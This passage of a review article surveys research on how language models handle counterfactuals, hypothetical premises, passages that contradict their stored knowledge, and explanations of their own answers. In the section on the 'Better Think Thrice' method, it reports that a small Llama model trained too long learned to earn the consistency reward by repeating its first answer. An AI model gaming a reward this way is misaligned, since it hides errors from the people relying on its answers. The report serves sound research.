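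Surprisingly, all five models were better at setting a fact aside when they had learned it more strongly. Li and colleagues suggest that facts that appear often in training data probably also appear often in suppositions, so the models may have had more examples to copy.

### From what happened to what would have happened

We can use common sense to work out what vegetarian cats would eat. Other questions about what would have happened have exact answers, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl described a three-step method for finding them.

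Suppose a pupil's mark *y* depends on her hours of study *x* and on *u*, which stands for everything else that affected her that day:

*y* = 2*x* + *u*

She studied for 3 hours and got 7. What would she have got if she had studied for 5?

1. **Infer the hidden circumstances from what happened.** Since 7 = 2 × 3 + *u*, *u* must be 1. Pearl calls this abduction.
2. **Change the cause.** Set *x* to 5 and leave *u* at 1. This is the intervention.
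3. **Recompute.** The mark would have been 2 × 5 + 1 = 11.

Suppose a different pupil, about whom nothing is known, is made to study for 5 hours. If *u* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, her mark will be 9, 10 or 11, and the best single guess is 10. This is a prediction about an intervention, and it needs no abduction because nothing has happened yet from which to infer *u*. In Pearl's notation, this prediction is P(*y* | do(*x* = 5)), while the counterfactual about the original pupil is P(*y*ₓ₌₅ | *x* = 3, *y* = 7), which also uses her actual study time and mark.

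Holding *u* at 1 serves the same purpose as closeness in the theories of Stalnaker and Lewis, except that here the equation determines what has to stay the same.

There is also a shortcut that avoids calculating *u*. Two more hours are worth four more marks, so the answer is 7 + 4. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) prove that a similar shortcut works for a broad class of equations, where the answer depends only on the observed values, the new *x* and the rule connecting them. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, only on sequences of number pairs. The networks learned to work out the rule from the pairs and apply it to a changed *x*. When the researchers removed attention, the component that carries information from one part of the input to another, the networks failed to learn the task.

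So the architecture can do this kind of calculation, but a chatbot trained on ordinary text may not do it when someone asks "what if?"

### Programs with a hidden number

Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Counterfactuals*, argue that many tests called "counterfactual" never require abduction. One such test asks models to add 27 and 62 in base nine, and the question contains everything needed to find the answer, 100. The vegetarian cats example doesn't require abduction either.

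Their own test uses short computer programs that contain a hidden number. One of the simpler programs takes an input *x* and a hidden whole number *r* between 2 and 8. If *x* is above 15, the program returns *x* + *r* when *r* is below 5 and *x* × *r* otherwise. If *x* is 15 or less, it returns *r* − *x*.

Suppose the input was 20 and the output was 23, and the model is asked what the output would have been if the input had been 10. Multiplying would have given at least 100, so the program must have added, and *r* is 3. With an input of 10, it would have returned 3 − 10 = −7. To turn this into a question about an intervention, the researchers reveal that *r* is 3. In many of the programs, several hidden values fit the observed output, and the model has to list every possible answer.

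With the hidden numbers revealed, the reasoning models o4-mini (from OpenAI) and QwQ-32B (from Alibaba) were nearly perfect. With the numbers hidden, the share of questions on which each model gave exactly the right set of answers was:

| Model | Simple branches | Longer branches | Loops | Three hidden numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76% | 90% | 74% | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | 55% | 73% | 59% | 41% |
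| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61% | 59% | 47% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 33% | 4% | 42% |

Vashishtha and colleagues write that the reasoning models got less than half of the counterfactual questions right. But o4-mini and QwQ-32B scored below half only on the programs with three hidden numbers, and o4-mini still got 90% right on the longer branches.

The three-number result is also the least trustworthy. In the paper's sample question, the program returned 3,640 for an input of 16. Several combinations of three numbers produce that output, and they lead to different answers for the new input. The question doesn't give the range the numbers come from, so it is hard to see how a model could know which answers to list.

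Even when the question is clear, working backwards from a program's output takes more work than running the program forwards, so part of the gap is ordinary computational difficulty. Similarly, a person who can multiply two large numbers but can't factor the product doesn't have a special problem with hypothetical situations.

The researchers also wrote word problems, which are closer to the way people ask such questions. In one, Ravi orders six catering trays at $68 each, with a 14% discount on the trays and an unknown service fee per tray, and the total is $353.88. What would 11 trays have cost? Six trays cost 6 × 68 × 0.86 = $350.88 after the discount, so the fees came to $3.00, or 50 cents a tray. Eleven trays would have cost 11 × 68 × 0.86 + 11 × 0.50 = $648.78.

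GPT-4o solved 69% of these problems and 93% of the versions that state the fee. Llama 3.3 70B solved 82% and 95%. Both models, which are now well out of date, did clearly worse when they had to infer something, but they still solved most of the problems.

To see where the models went wrong, Vashishtha and colleagues had o4-mini grade the written reasoning separately for planning and for calculation. Larger Qwen models calculated better but did not plan better. Some of the failures are easy to recognise, as when a model wrote that it would assume *r* = 3 because the problem was otherwise too complex. However, o4-mini was instructed to give the lowest planning mark to an answer that starts by trying every possible value of *r*. This method is clumsy, but if *r* can only be a number from 2 to 8, it is a sound way to find which values fit. The planning scores may therefore underrate some models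 that did infer the hidden number.

### What training on programs taught

The researchers then trained three small Qwen models on programs with simple branches, in two ways. Some copies learned to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model. Others got a reward whenever their final answer was right, and had to find their own way there. These are the results for the largest of the three, which has 7 billion parameters:

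| Test | Before training | After imitation | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple branches, as in training | 14% | 59% | 68% |
| Longer branches | 28% | 42% | 58% |
| Three hidden numbers | 18% | 23% | 36% |
| Loops | 3% | 2% | 8% |

Imitation worked well on programs like those in the training set but did little or nothing for programs with loops. Rewards helped everywhere. Although the training used only code, rewards also improved all three models' scores on word problems like Ravi's. Imitation did not help with the word problems.

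This is decent evidence that a model can learn to look for hidden circumstances in one setting and then do it in another. The transfer is limited, since the score on loops is still only 8%. According to the researchers' analysis, the rewarded models mostly had the right plan by then but made mistakes in the arithmetic.

### Changing a question and changing it back

Questions with known answers take a lot of work to write, so *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that doesn't need any. The model answers a question, makes up a change to it and answers the changed version, then undoes the change and answers again. The first and last answers should be the same. The researchers call this double counterfactual consistency.

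In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions, of which a quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analogue and the rest are OLED. Microsoft's Phi-4 correctly calculated that 25 were OLED. It then added a hypothetical promotion that sold five more smart TVs while the total stayed at 40, which left 20 OLED sets. It passed because it got 25 again when it cancelled the promotion.

Phi-4 failed on a question about toys. Sophie has 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 rings and a tube of bouncy balls, 62 toys in all, so the tube holds 14 balls. The model changed the total to 70 and correctly got 22 balls. When it changed the total back to 62, it also changed the number of stuffed animals from 8 to 6, and so got 16 balls instead of 14.

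Lin and colleagues tried this on six small open models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. On GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, most of the models were more accurate than they were consistent, possibly because they had memorised some of the answers. On CruxEval, a set of problems about short Python programs, consistency was generally higher than accuracy.

The test measures less than its name suggests. It doesn't check the middle answer, so a model that has restored the original question can pass by solving it again from the beginning, as Phi-4 did in the problem about the televisions. Phi-4 could have got the promotion wrong and still passed. The model also has nothing hidden to infer, so in Pearl's terms the questions are about interventions rather than counterfactuals. The test does catch models that can't keep track of what they changed, and the problem about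 Sophie's stuffed animals suggests that this is a real weakness in small models.

To use the method as a remedy, the model keeps trying until its first and last answers agree, which took 3.97 attempts on average. Each test used 15 random batches of 64 problems. The method clearly improved accuracy on school problems with an added condition, such as a man who reveals his age only if he is much older than his sister. Using agreement as a reward in training did slightly better. On Python problems that already contained a counterfactual, the method helped the Llama models and made the others worse.

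It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from using counterfactuals. People have long known that models do better when they answer several times and keep an answer the attempts agree on. Lin and colleagues compared their filter with single answers, with and without solved examples in the prompt. They did not compare it with a filter that asks the unchanged question twice and tries again until the answers match. That comparison would have shown whether the change and its reversal add anything.

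Rewarding agreement can also encourage a model to cheat, because it can earn the reward by repeating its first answer. One small Llama model did this when the researchers trained it for longer than they recommend. In the last step, it reasoned that the man would give a random number, but it still wrote 55, its first answer. That answer was already wrong, because the model had mistakenly concluded that 55 is at least 63.

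### What if smartphones had never caught on?

Most real questions about what would have happened have no equations for working out the answer. For example, nobody knows for certain what the world would be like if few people had ever adopted smartphones, and two good answers might have little in common.

In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 such questions for a test called WhatIfBench. They selected them from 611 candidates, from sources including the xkcd *What If* site and an alternate history forum. The final set has 113 questions about science and technology, 79 about history and society, and 28 that mix the two.

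Because there is no single right answer, the researchers grade the reasoning. GPT-5.4 first turns an answer into a causal graph by splitting it into short claims and linking them with arrows, with labels such as "cause", "result" or "contrast". For an essay on what would have happened if American women had flown combat missions in the Second World War, the graph might contain an arrow from "women are killed in combat" to "Americans argue about women's equality decades earlier".

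The model's final score is the average of two grades:

- **The process grade** is the share of causal arrows that GPT-5.4 accepts when it checks each one against the essay. It accepts an arrow only if the essay states both claims and makes the link between them explicit.
- **The rubric grade** comes from a list of criteria written for that question. GPT-5.4 gives each criterion from 1 to 10 points and the total becomes a percentage. One essay about the women pilots got 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5, which is 25 points out of 50, or 50%.

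| Model | Process | Rubric | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models. The same six models scored between 90% and 93% on IfQA, an older test of what-if questions with short answers.

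Wang and colleagues sorted the faults in answers that scored below 60. An answer could have several faults. The most common for every model was the causal gap, a jump from one event to another without the steps in between. It appeared in 49% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 60% to 70% of those from the other models. Other faults included breaking the chain of events into disconnected pieces, not explaining how one thing would bring about another, and missing requirements in the rubric.

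The remaining fault, premise drift, matters most for telling suppositions from facts. An answer drifts when it departs from the hypothetical situation in the question. Wang and colleagues found premise drift in 15% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and in 30% to 39% of those from the other five models. These are shares of the weak answers only, so the rates across all answers are lower unless the good answers drifted as often.

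### How much the grades mean

The researchers checked their grader, GPT-5.4, in several ways. Answers that merely restated the question got 6 points out of 100. Asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter essays hardly changed its score. Because GPT-5.4 might favour a model from its own family, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 grade everything again. It ranked the six models in the same order, and the final scores changed by 0.6 points on average. The automatic scores correlated with human scores at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between human graders.

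So the ranking is fairly solid. The paper's larger conclusion is that counterfactual reasoning breaks down in these models. That depends on the absolute scores being meaningful, and the grading is much weaker support for those.

One reason is that the grader is harsh by design. Its instructions for the arrows describe it as "adversarially strict" and require it to reject any link when in doubt. If it is undecided between two rubric scores, it must pick the lower one. Another reason is that the arrows are sometimes wrong. Human checkers accepted between 89% and 92% of them, so even a flawless essay could lose several points because GPT-5.4 had misread it.

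The rubrics also cover things the questions don't mention. The models received a question and an instruction to answer it carefully and directly. The essay on women pilots took the premise as given and described what would probably have followed. It got 3 out of 10 on the first criterion because it didn't explain which earlier change in American society would have made the policy possible. It lost more points for not comparing the Americans with Soviet women pilots. A historian answering the same question in the same number of words might well have left out both.

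Nobody knows how such a historian would score, because WhatIfBench, like the Zogloxian test, has no human baseline.

Another limitation of the process grade, which the researchers acknowledge, is that it depends on whether the essay supports its own links, not on whether those links are true. An essay that clearly explains how a world without smartphones would have led to the return of the telegraph could get full marks for process.

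Some of the more detailed findings also look fragile. Wang and colleagues report that models reason better about science than about history, and with the standard prompt GPT-5.5 did get process grades of 73 for science and 57 for history. But when they told it to reason explicitly about causes, the order reversed, with 64 for science and 68 for history.

These models often leave out steps when they explain how one thing would lead to another, as do people who write for alternate-history forums.

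### What would have changed the model's own answer?

People also ask models for counterfactuals about the models' own answers. Suppose a model reads the record of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 and rates his risk of heart disease as high. His doctor asks what change to the record would have made the model say "low". The model replies that it would have said "low" if his blood pressure had been 110.

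This claim is easy to check, unlike one about smartphones, because the doctor can open a new conversation and enter the same record with 110 in place of 135. Researchers call the explanation valid if the model's answer changes, and minimal if no smaller change to the record would have been enough. If the answer switches at 120, then "110" is valid but not minimal, and "125" is too small a change to be valid.

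*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models on six datasets and found that success varied widely by task. When asked to edit a sentence from a film review so that they would judge it differently, six of the seven models succeeded 84% to 99% of the time. When asked to edit a mathematics problem so that their own answer would become a particular number, the models succeeded 0% to 13% of the time.

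In one of these problems, Ken fills a box with sweets until it weighs 2 pounds, triples the weight with brownies, adds another 2 pounds, and then doubles the total. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16. When the researchers asked it to change the problem so that the answer would be 25, it raised the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to that version is 22, but the model answered 26 when the researchers gave it that version as a new problem.

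The mathematics results probably understate the models' ability. Reaching a particular number is much harder than changing a "negative" to a "positive", and the researchers asked for the answer without any working. A model could have written a good revision and then made an arithmetic mistake.

They also found that success on the mathematics problems rose sharply when the earlier conversation stayed in view, from 0% to 86% for one Mistral model. The conversation showed which answer the model was supposed to give, so a user who checks an explanation in the same chat may get a meaningless confirmation.

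Changing an answer is also easy if the change to the case can be any size. To test whether models' changes were minimal, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, needed to know the smallest change that would have worked. They built three small datasets on incomes, house prices and heart disease, each with between 1,600 and 1,936 possible cases, and had every model judge every case. This showed everywhere that each model's answer switches.

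When asked simply for a change that would alter their answer, the models nearly always found one, but it was usually far too big. OpenAI's o3 found one every time, but on house prices it overshot the smallest change that would have worked by an average of 42% of the full range of the data. When asked what would have made it value a house at more than $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it described the biggest house available, with four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, which is correct but doesn't help the owner.

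When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models made the opposite mistake. On the income data, the share of changes that altered the answer fell from 97% to 36%, averaged over seven models. The models found the exact smallest change only 15% of the time across the three datasets, and no model did so more than 32% of the time on any dataset.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out some explanations that would have excused the models' failures. Llama 3.3 70B's answers hardly depended on how the question was worded, so there was a stable boundary for it to find. In a separate test, o3 always picked the closest of four cases, so measuring the size of a change was not its problem. The researchers then read 30 samples of a DeepSeek model's reasoning, and none of them considered what the model itself would answer. The reasoning treated the judgement as some other system's.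 Telling the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

They think the cause may be training, which rewards models for predicting text and solving problems but not for predicting their own behavior in another conversation. That is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) later found more encouraging results on validity in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, which compared ten Llama and Qwen models of different sizes on film reviews and judgements of entailment. On film reviews, the smallest Llama changed its own verdict with 4% of its edits, and the largest with 89%. Across all the models, each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues had found no such advantage for more capable models, but they also measured whether each change was the smallest possible.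 Kalyvas and colleagues set a looser requirement, checking that the edited text stayed close to the original.

The researchers also asked the models to name the decisive words first and then edit only those. These edits more closely matched the words that people had marked as important, but they didn't reliably change the model's answer more often. So an explanation can become more convincing to a human reader without describing the model more accurately.

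An explanation can be useful without being exact. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes judging a model's explanations by whether they help an observer predict what it will do with similar inputs, and argues that they do help. This is compatible with the other results. An explanation that attributes a rating to blood pressure may well help a doctor guess how the model will rate the next patient, even if the "110" is wrong.

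The specific number is much less trustworthy, but it is easy to check. If a new conversation with 110 still gives "high", the explanation was false. If it gives "low", the doctor can try the value halfway between 110 and 135 and keep halving the gap. About five more queries will find the switching point to within a unit, provided there is only one. Lowering the patient's blood pressure to that point would change the model's rating, but whether his heart health would improve to match is a separate counterfactual.

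## Does what a model already knows distort its reading?

When a supplied text is false, some researchers expect a model to follow the text anyway, and others expect it to give the true answer.

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked OpenAI's o4-mini whom Joe Biden picked as health secretary in December 2020. The answer is Xavier Becerra, but the passage they supplied named Julian Castro. They count "Becerra" as correct because they grade answers on whether they are true. A test of context-faithfulness would count "Castro" as correct instead.

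The right standard depends on the task. A person who asks a search assistant about Biden's cabinet wants to hear about Becerra. An editor who has a model list every claim in a draft article for a colleague to check needs the list to include Castro, because silently correcting the draft would hide the mistake.

The standards can disagree about hypothetical statements too, even when the text contains nothing false. Suppose a different passage contains only the sentence "Biden may have picked Becerra":

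| Passage | Response | Follow the text | Give the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden picked Castro. | Castro | right | wrong |
| Biden picked Castro. | Becerra | wrong | right |
| Biden may have picked Becerra. | Becerra | wrong | right |
| Biden may have picked Becerra. | None | right | no answer |

Basmov and colleagues judged their models' answers by the text, so they counted "women's rights" as an error when the text stated only that Mary Wollstonecraft might have fought for them.

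### From swapped names to FaithEval

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues took passages that answer a question and replaced the answer with another name of the same type. Models often gave the original name from memory.

According to Lai and Huang, however, Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models readily accept a false claim if the passage makes a coherent case for it. ClashEval, a test from the same year, showed that false passages can override answers that models otherwise get right. Swapping a name in a passage probably makes a weaker case, since the rest of the passage still describes the original person.

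Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) used coherent passages in *FaithEval* and still found models answering from memory. They took about 1,000 multiple-choice school science questions and had a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option, such as the claim that wood is magnetic. They told 18 models to answer using only the passage, so the invented answer was the correct response. GPT-4o got 96.3% of the questions right without a passage, but when given one, it chose the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. People who tried a sample of the questions scored 95%.

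*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) lists scores in which larger models often did worse than smaller ones. It suggests that larger models rely more heavily on knowledge stored in their parameters.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 68.5% | 55.2% |
| Phi-3 | 75.7% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 55.7% | 55.7% |
| Command R | 69.3% | 73.6% |

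The pattern is far from universal, but the drop for Llama 3.1 is hard to attribute to poor reading. The larger Llama beat the smaller one by 10.3 points in another part of FaithEval, where the passage lacks the answer and the model should reply "unknown". The likelier explanation is that the larger model knows more science that contradicts the false passages. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, found something similar with 14 models in 13 languages. Models that recalled more facts were often worse at following a text that placed a famous person in a different country.

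A model can also easily treat FaithEval's questions as a science test despite the instruction, because they look like exam questions and the true answer is among the options.

The passages that lack an answer are more like the Zogloxian test, and the models of 2024 also did badly on them. Microsoft's Phi-3 medium answered 75.8% of the questions correctly from the original passages, but after the researchers removed the evidence, it replied "unknown" only 7.4% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning helped, but the best model still reached only 71.8%.

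There are no known scores on the contradicting passages for the leading models of late 2026. The newest figures, from *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026), cover six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, all small by current standards. On average, these models followed the contradicting passages 63.6% of the time and replied "unknown" to 44.1% of the passages that lack the answer.

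### Giving the passage more weight

A stricter instruction barely helps such models. When Lee and colleagues told them to follow the passage even if it contradicted their knowledge, the score on contradicting passages rose from 63.6% to 64.8%. Memorised phrases are also hard to override. When told to end a well-known quotation with a different word, the models used that word only 66% of the time.

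The researchers had more success with changing how the model picks its words. A model gives every possible next word a probability. Lee and colleagues also run the model on two altered prompts, one that tells it to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, and one with an unrelated passage. Let ℓ(*y*) be the logarithm of the probability of a word *y* with the normal prompt, ℓ_D(*y*) the logarithm with the reversed instruction, and ℓ_E(*y*) the logarithm with the unrelated passage. The model then picks words by the score

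*s*(*y*) = ℓ(*y*) + (ℓ(*y*) − ℓ_D(*y*)) + ½(ℓ(*y*) − ℓ_E(*y*)).

A word gains probability if it is more likely with the real instruction than with the reversed one, or with the real passage than with an unrelated one. In one of the test passages, Paige O'Hara plays Captain Phasma in *Star Wars*, a part actually played by Gwendoline Christie. Suppose the odds of "O'Hara" against "Christie" are 2 to 3 with the normal prompt, 1 to 3 with the reversed instruction and 1 to 150 with the unrelated passage. The real instruction doubles the odds. The real passage multiplies them by 100, which the factor ½ reduces to √100, or 10. The new odds are ⅔ × 2 × 10, or about 13 to 1 in favour of O'Hara.

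This raised the score on contradicting passages to 70.0% and the share of correct "unknown" replies to 50.0%, without lowering average accuracy on ordinary passages. It takes about three times as much computation. An older method, which compares the normal prompt with the question alone, works about as well on contradicting passages but causes more wrong answers on ordinary ones. With that method, Llama 3.1 8B answered "not provided" when asked for the year of an American Olympic hockey victory, even though the passage included it. The year was already likely from the question alone, so the passage did little to raise its probability.

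### Restating false data

A model that answers a question can rely on either the text or its memory. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) the simpler task of turning data into sentences.

Each input lists one to nine facts in the form "subject | relation | object". The researchers built 1,023 factual inputs from local knowledge about the Czech Republic and Slovakia. They then replaced names and dates with other real ones to make 912 contradicting inputs, and with invented ones to make 912 imaginary inputs. This gave 2,847 inputs in all. The models had to express every fact, without adding or changing anything, in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language with about 25,000 speakers in Germany.

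The result was more than 100,000 texts, too many for people to grade. Another language model, Kimi K3, scored each one from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it matched the input. On the inputs that exist in all three versions, the averages were:

| Models | Factual | Imaginary | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
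| All | 4.49 | 4.46 | 4.44 |

Inputs that contradict what a model knows lowered scores by 0.049 points before rounding. Imaginary inputs, which have nothing to conflict with, lowered them by 0.030 points, so the conflict itself accounts for only about 0.02 points. Writing in Upper Sorbian instead of English lowered scores by 1.41 points.

Even the 0.049-point penalty may come from the grader, Kimi. The researchers scored 648 of the texts themselves, and Kimi gave higher scores than they did, by 0.35 points on factual inputs but only 0.16 on contradicting ones. That 0.19-point difference is almost four times the penalty.

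DeepSeek V4 Pro, which graded the same texts, put the penalty at 0.177. It was the less reliable grader, matching a person's score on 48% of the 108 texts set aside for checking, compared with 71% for Kimi. A team using only DeepSeek would have reported a knowledge conflict more than three times as large as Kimi's and attributed it to the models. Earlier claims that rest on one automatic grader therefore deserve some suspicion. FaithEval's result doesn't have this weakness, because its scoring program just checked whether the response contained the expected answer.

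The small penalty is also open to doubt because an input can't conflict with a model's knowledge if the model never learned the relevant fact. The researchers chose local facts partly because models know fewer of them. When asked to sort the inputs into factual, imaginary and contradicting, the best model was right only 54% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. But when the researchers grouped the inputs by how each model had classed them, large models restated the contradicting ones about as faithfully (4.92) as the factual ones (4.94). Only the small models did much worse on inputs they had classed as contradicting (3.44 against 3.88).

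Models occasionally wrote what they already knew instead of the fact they were given. For example, Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain but wrote 1620, the true year. Adding an instruction to treat every listed fact as authoritative did not help, and the average score fell by 0.012 points.

These findings are consistent with the 2024 reading test. A model that restates data only has to include everything in the input, but a model that may abstain has to judge whether the text answers the question, and stored knowledge can affect that judgement. It did so most when the text used "might" or "would have", whereas Kochelka and colleagues' inputs are all plain statements.

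### A check that made things worse

Lai and Huang studied the opposite fault, in which a model knows the truth but repeats a false text. They used 3,629 questions about news events, 1,827 on events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the models' knowledge ends, and 1,802 on events from November 2024 to April 2026, after it ends. For each question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a passage that supports the true answer, one that supports a plausible false answer, and one that leaves the question open. They also asked each model every question without a passage, to find out what it already knew.

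With the baseline prompt, a model may use both the passage and its own knowledge, and should give the answer it believes if the two disagree. With the checking prompt, the model first checks whether the passage is sufficient, relevant, consistent and trustworthy. It then answers mainly from the passage, or abstains if the passage fails the check.

The checking prompt sounds safer. On the older events, it led all five models to adopt more false answers, and it also cost them correct answers when the passage was true. (The sixth model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered only the questions on newer events.)

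| Model | False answers adopted: baseline | False answers adopted: checking | Right with true passage: baseline | Right with true passage: checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |

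When given false passages, o4-mini switched to the false answer on 976 of 1,825 questions and away from it on 6, a net rise of about 53 percentage points in the share of false answers. It had answered 707 of those 976 questions correctly with the baseline prompt.

The checking prompt tells the model to check the passage and sets a rule for which source takes priority. The check is mostly whether the passage fits the question and is consistent with itself, so a fluent false passage passes. The model then has to answer from that passage, even if its own knowledge contradicts it. The prompt lets the model use that knowledge to spot obvious contradictions, but this evidently did not help much.

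To separate the check from the rule, Lai and Huang wrote another prompt that gives the passage priority without asking for a check. They tried it on the 902 newest questions. These are the shares of false answers that three of the models adopted:

| Model | Baseline | Passage has priority, no check | Passage has priority, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 82.3% | 97.3% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.6% | 97.0% | 92.8% |
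| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.7% | 96.7% | 79.2% |

The priority rule alone raised adoption in all five models that Lai and Huang compared this way, and the prompt with the check lowered it again, by 17.5 points for Llama but only 1.8 for o4-mini. So the priority rule seems to cause the harm, while the check helps some models much more than others. However, the prompts also differ in wording, and Lai and Huang did not repeat the comparison on the older events, where the damage was greatest. On the newer events, none of the models got more than 10% right without a passage, so they had few correct answers to lose.

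With true passages, nearly all the lost correct answers became abstentions. GPT-5.1 abstained on 536 of the 550 questions it no longer answered correctly. On 186 questions, it repeated the false passage's answer but abstained when it read the true passage. Some abstentions may have been reasonable, because the automatic checks confirmed only that the right answer appears somewhere in the true passage, and a passage can include an answer without supporting it. The baseline prompt let models fill such gaps from memory.

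A prompt that warns of deliberately misleading passages and gives priority to the model's own knowledge restored most of the correct answers lost to false passages. GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of the 552 correct answers it had given up for false ones, and o4-mini recovered 611 of 707. On the older events, accuracy with true passages stayed within a point of the baseline. But a warning can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and o4-mini still adopted 75.2% of the false answers on the newest events.

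All these figures use the truth as the standard. If o4-mini's job had been to report what the passage contains, the checking prompt would have improved its score from 33.9% to 87.0%, and the warning would have been a bad idea. Abstaining on true passages, which do support the answer, is a fault by either standard.

The baseline results also seem to conflict with FaithEval. DeepSeek-V3 adopted the false answer to 63% of the older questions it could answer correctly without a passage, even though the prompt told it to give the answer it believed. In FaithEval, by contrast, GPT-4o often did not follow a passage about school science when told to use nothing else. Models have probably stored school science much more firmly than facts such as the name of a caucus that two members of Congress tried to form in 2021.

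Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and graded the responses. No person checked its grades, although GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of a sample of them. The models are also out of date. The newest, GPT-5.1, came out in November 2025.

### Rules that contradict training

A text can conflict with a model's training by changing the rules instead of the facts. CosmicAI's *Exploring the question "Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning..."* (2026) describes a test by Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues that uses computer programs with redefined symbols. In one version, "+" and "−" swap meanings, so 5 + 3 is 2. In the other, letters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script stand for operations such as addition and subtraction.

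The rare letters serve the same purpose as the Zogloxians. A model that fails on both the rare letters and the swapped signs has trouble applying stated rules at all, whereas one that fails only on the swapped signs has trouble when the rules conflict with what it already knows.

The models had to predict a program's final state, the rules that apply to it, and the steps it goes through. Of eleven models, only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was reliable on all three tasks, and even it failed on programs with nested loops and complicated branches. Such programs are also harder to trace under ordinary rules, so these failures don't show how much the conflict with what the models already knew affected their answers. Newer models may also do much better. Reasoning greatly improved DeepSeek V4 Flash's ability to apply stated rules about possibility and necessity.

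A rule that reverses every answer is much easier to follow, because the model only has to flip its answer at the end, whereas it has to apply a swapped plus sign correctly every time the sign appears. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B got 99.0% of general factual questions right when nothing came before them, but only 11.8% after a prompt that set up an "opposite day". The game called for wrong answers, so the low score means Gemma mostly followed it. It did so less well on questions about its own identity, where it still gave the true answer 26.7% of the time.

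### Where the conflict still matters

When a large model restates plain statements, a conflict with the facts it has stored has almost no effect. A company that uses such a model to turn records into sentences should worry more about how well it writes the language.

Questions are riskier, because a model may wrongly favour either its memory or the text, depending on the model and the prompt. Small open models still answer from memory fairly often when a text contradicts it. Several widely used models of 2025 did the reverse and gave up correct answers because the prompt favoured the passage. "Check the passage carefully" doesn't tell a model whether to trust the passage or its memory, so whoever writes the prompt has to decide that separately. A tool that summarises contracts should follow the contract, but one that answers questions from web pages of unknown quality should not always follow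 the page. It isn't known how the strongest current models handle either case.

Hypothetical statements that happen to match a fact have received the least attention. If a model reads "Biden may have picked Becerra" and reports that Biden picked Becerra, its answer is true, so a test that checks answers against the facts instead of the text will accept it. None of the newer experiments on knowledge conflicts includes sentences like this one. In the 2024 reading test, models reported a possibility as fact more often when the sentence matched what they had stored.

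## How do models represent, and learn from, claims that are not asserted as true?

A model's stored knowledge can distort how it interprets a text, but that knowledge also came from texts, and their authors didn't mean all of it as fact. Training data include novels, thought experiments, hoaxes and articles debunking hoaxes. A model has to learn, for example, who Harry Potter is without concluding that Britain has a school for wizards.

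Some researchers look inside trained models for signs that they distinguish possible events from impossible ones. Others train models on false claims with warnings attached, then test whether the models treat those claims as true. So far, models have been much better at distinguishing possible from impossible events than at learning from the warnings that a claim is false.

### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

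In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 sets of phrases describing probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events. For example, chilling a drink using ice is probable, using snow is improbable, and using fire is impossible. "Chilling a drink using yesterday" is inconceivable because it doesn't describe anything. They asked 149 people to sort the phrases into these four categories and another 50 to rate how likely each event was.

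| Kind of event | Answers that matched the researchers' label | Average likelihood rating (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | 83% | 4.2 |

People rated impossible and inconceivable events equally unlikely but could usually tell them apart, so they must use something besides likelihood.

Hu and colleagues then measured how surprising each ending was to several versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3:

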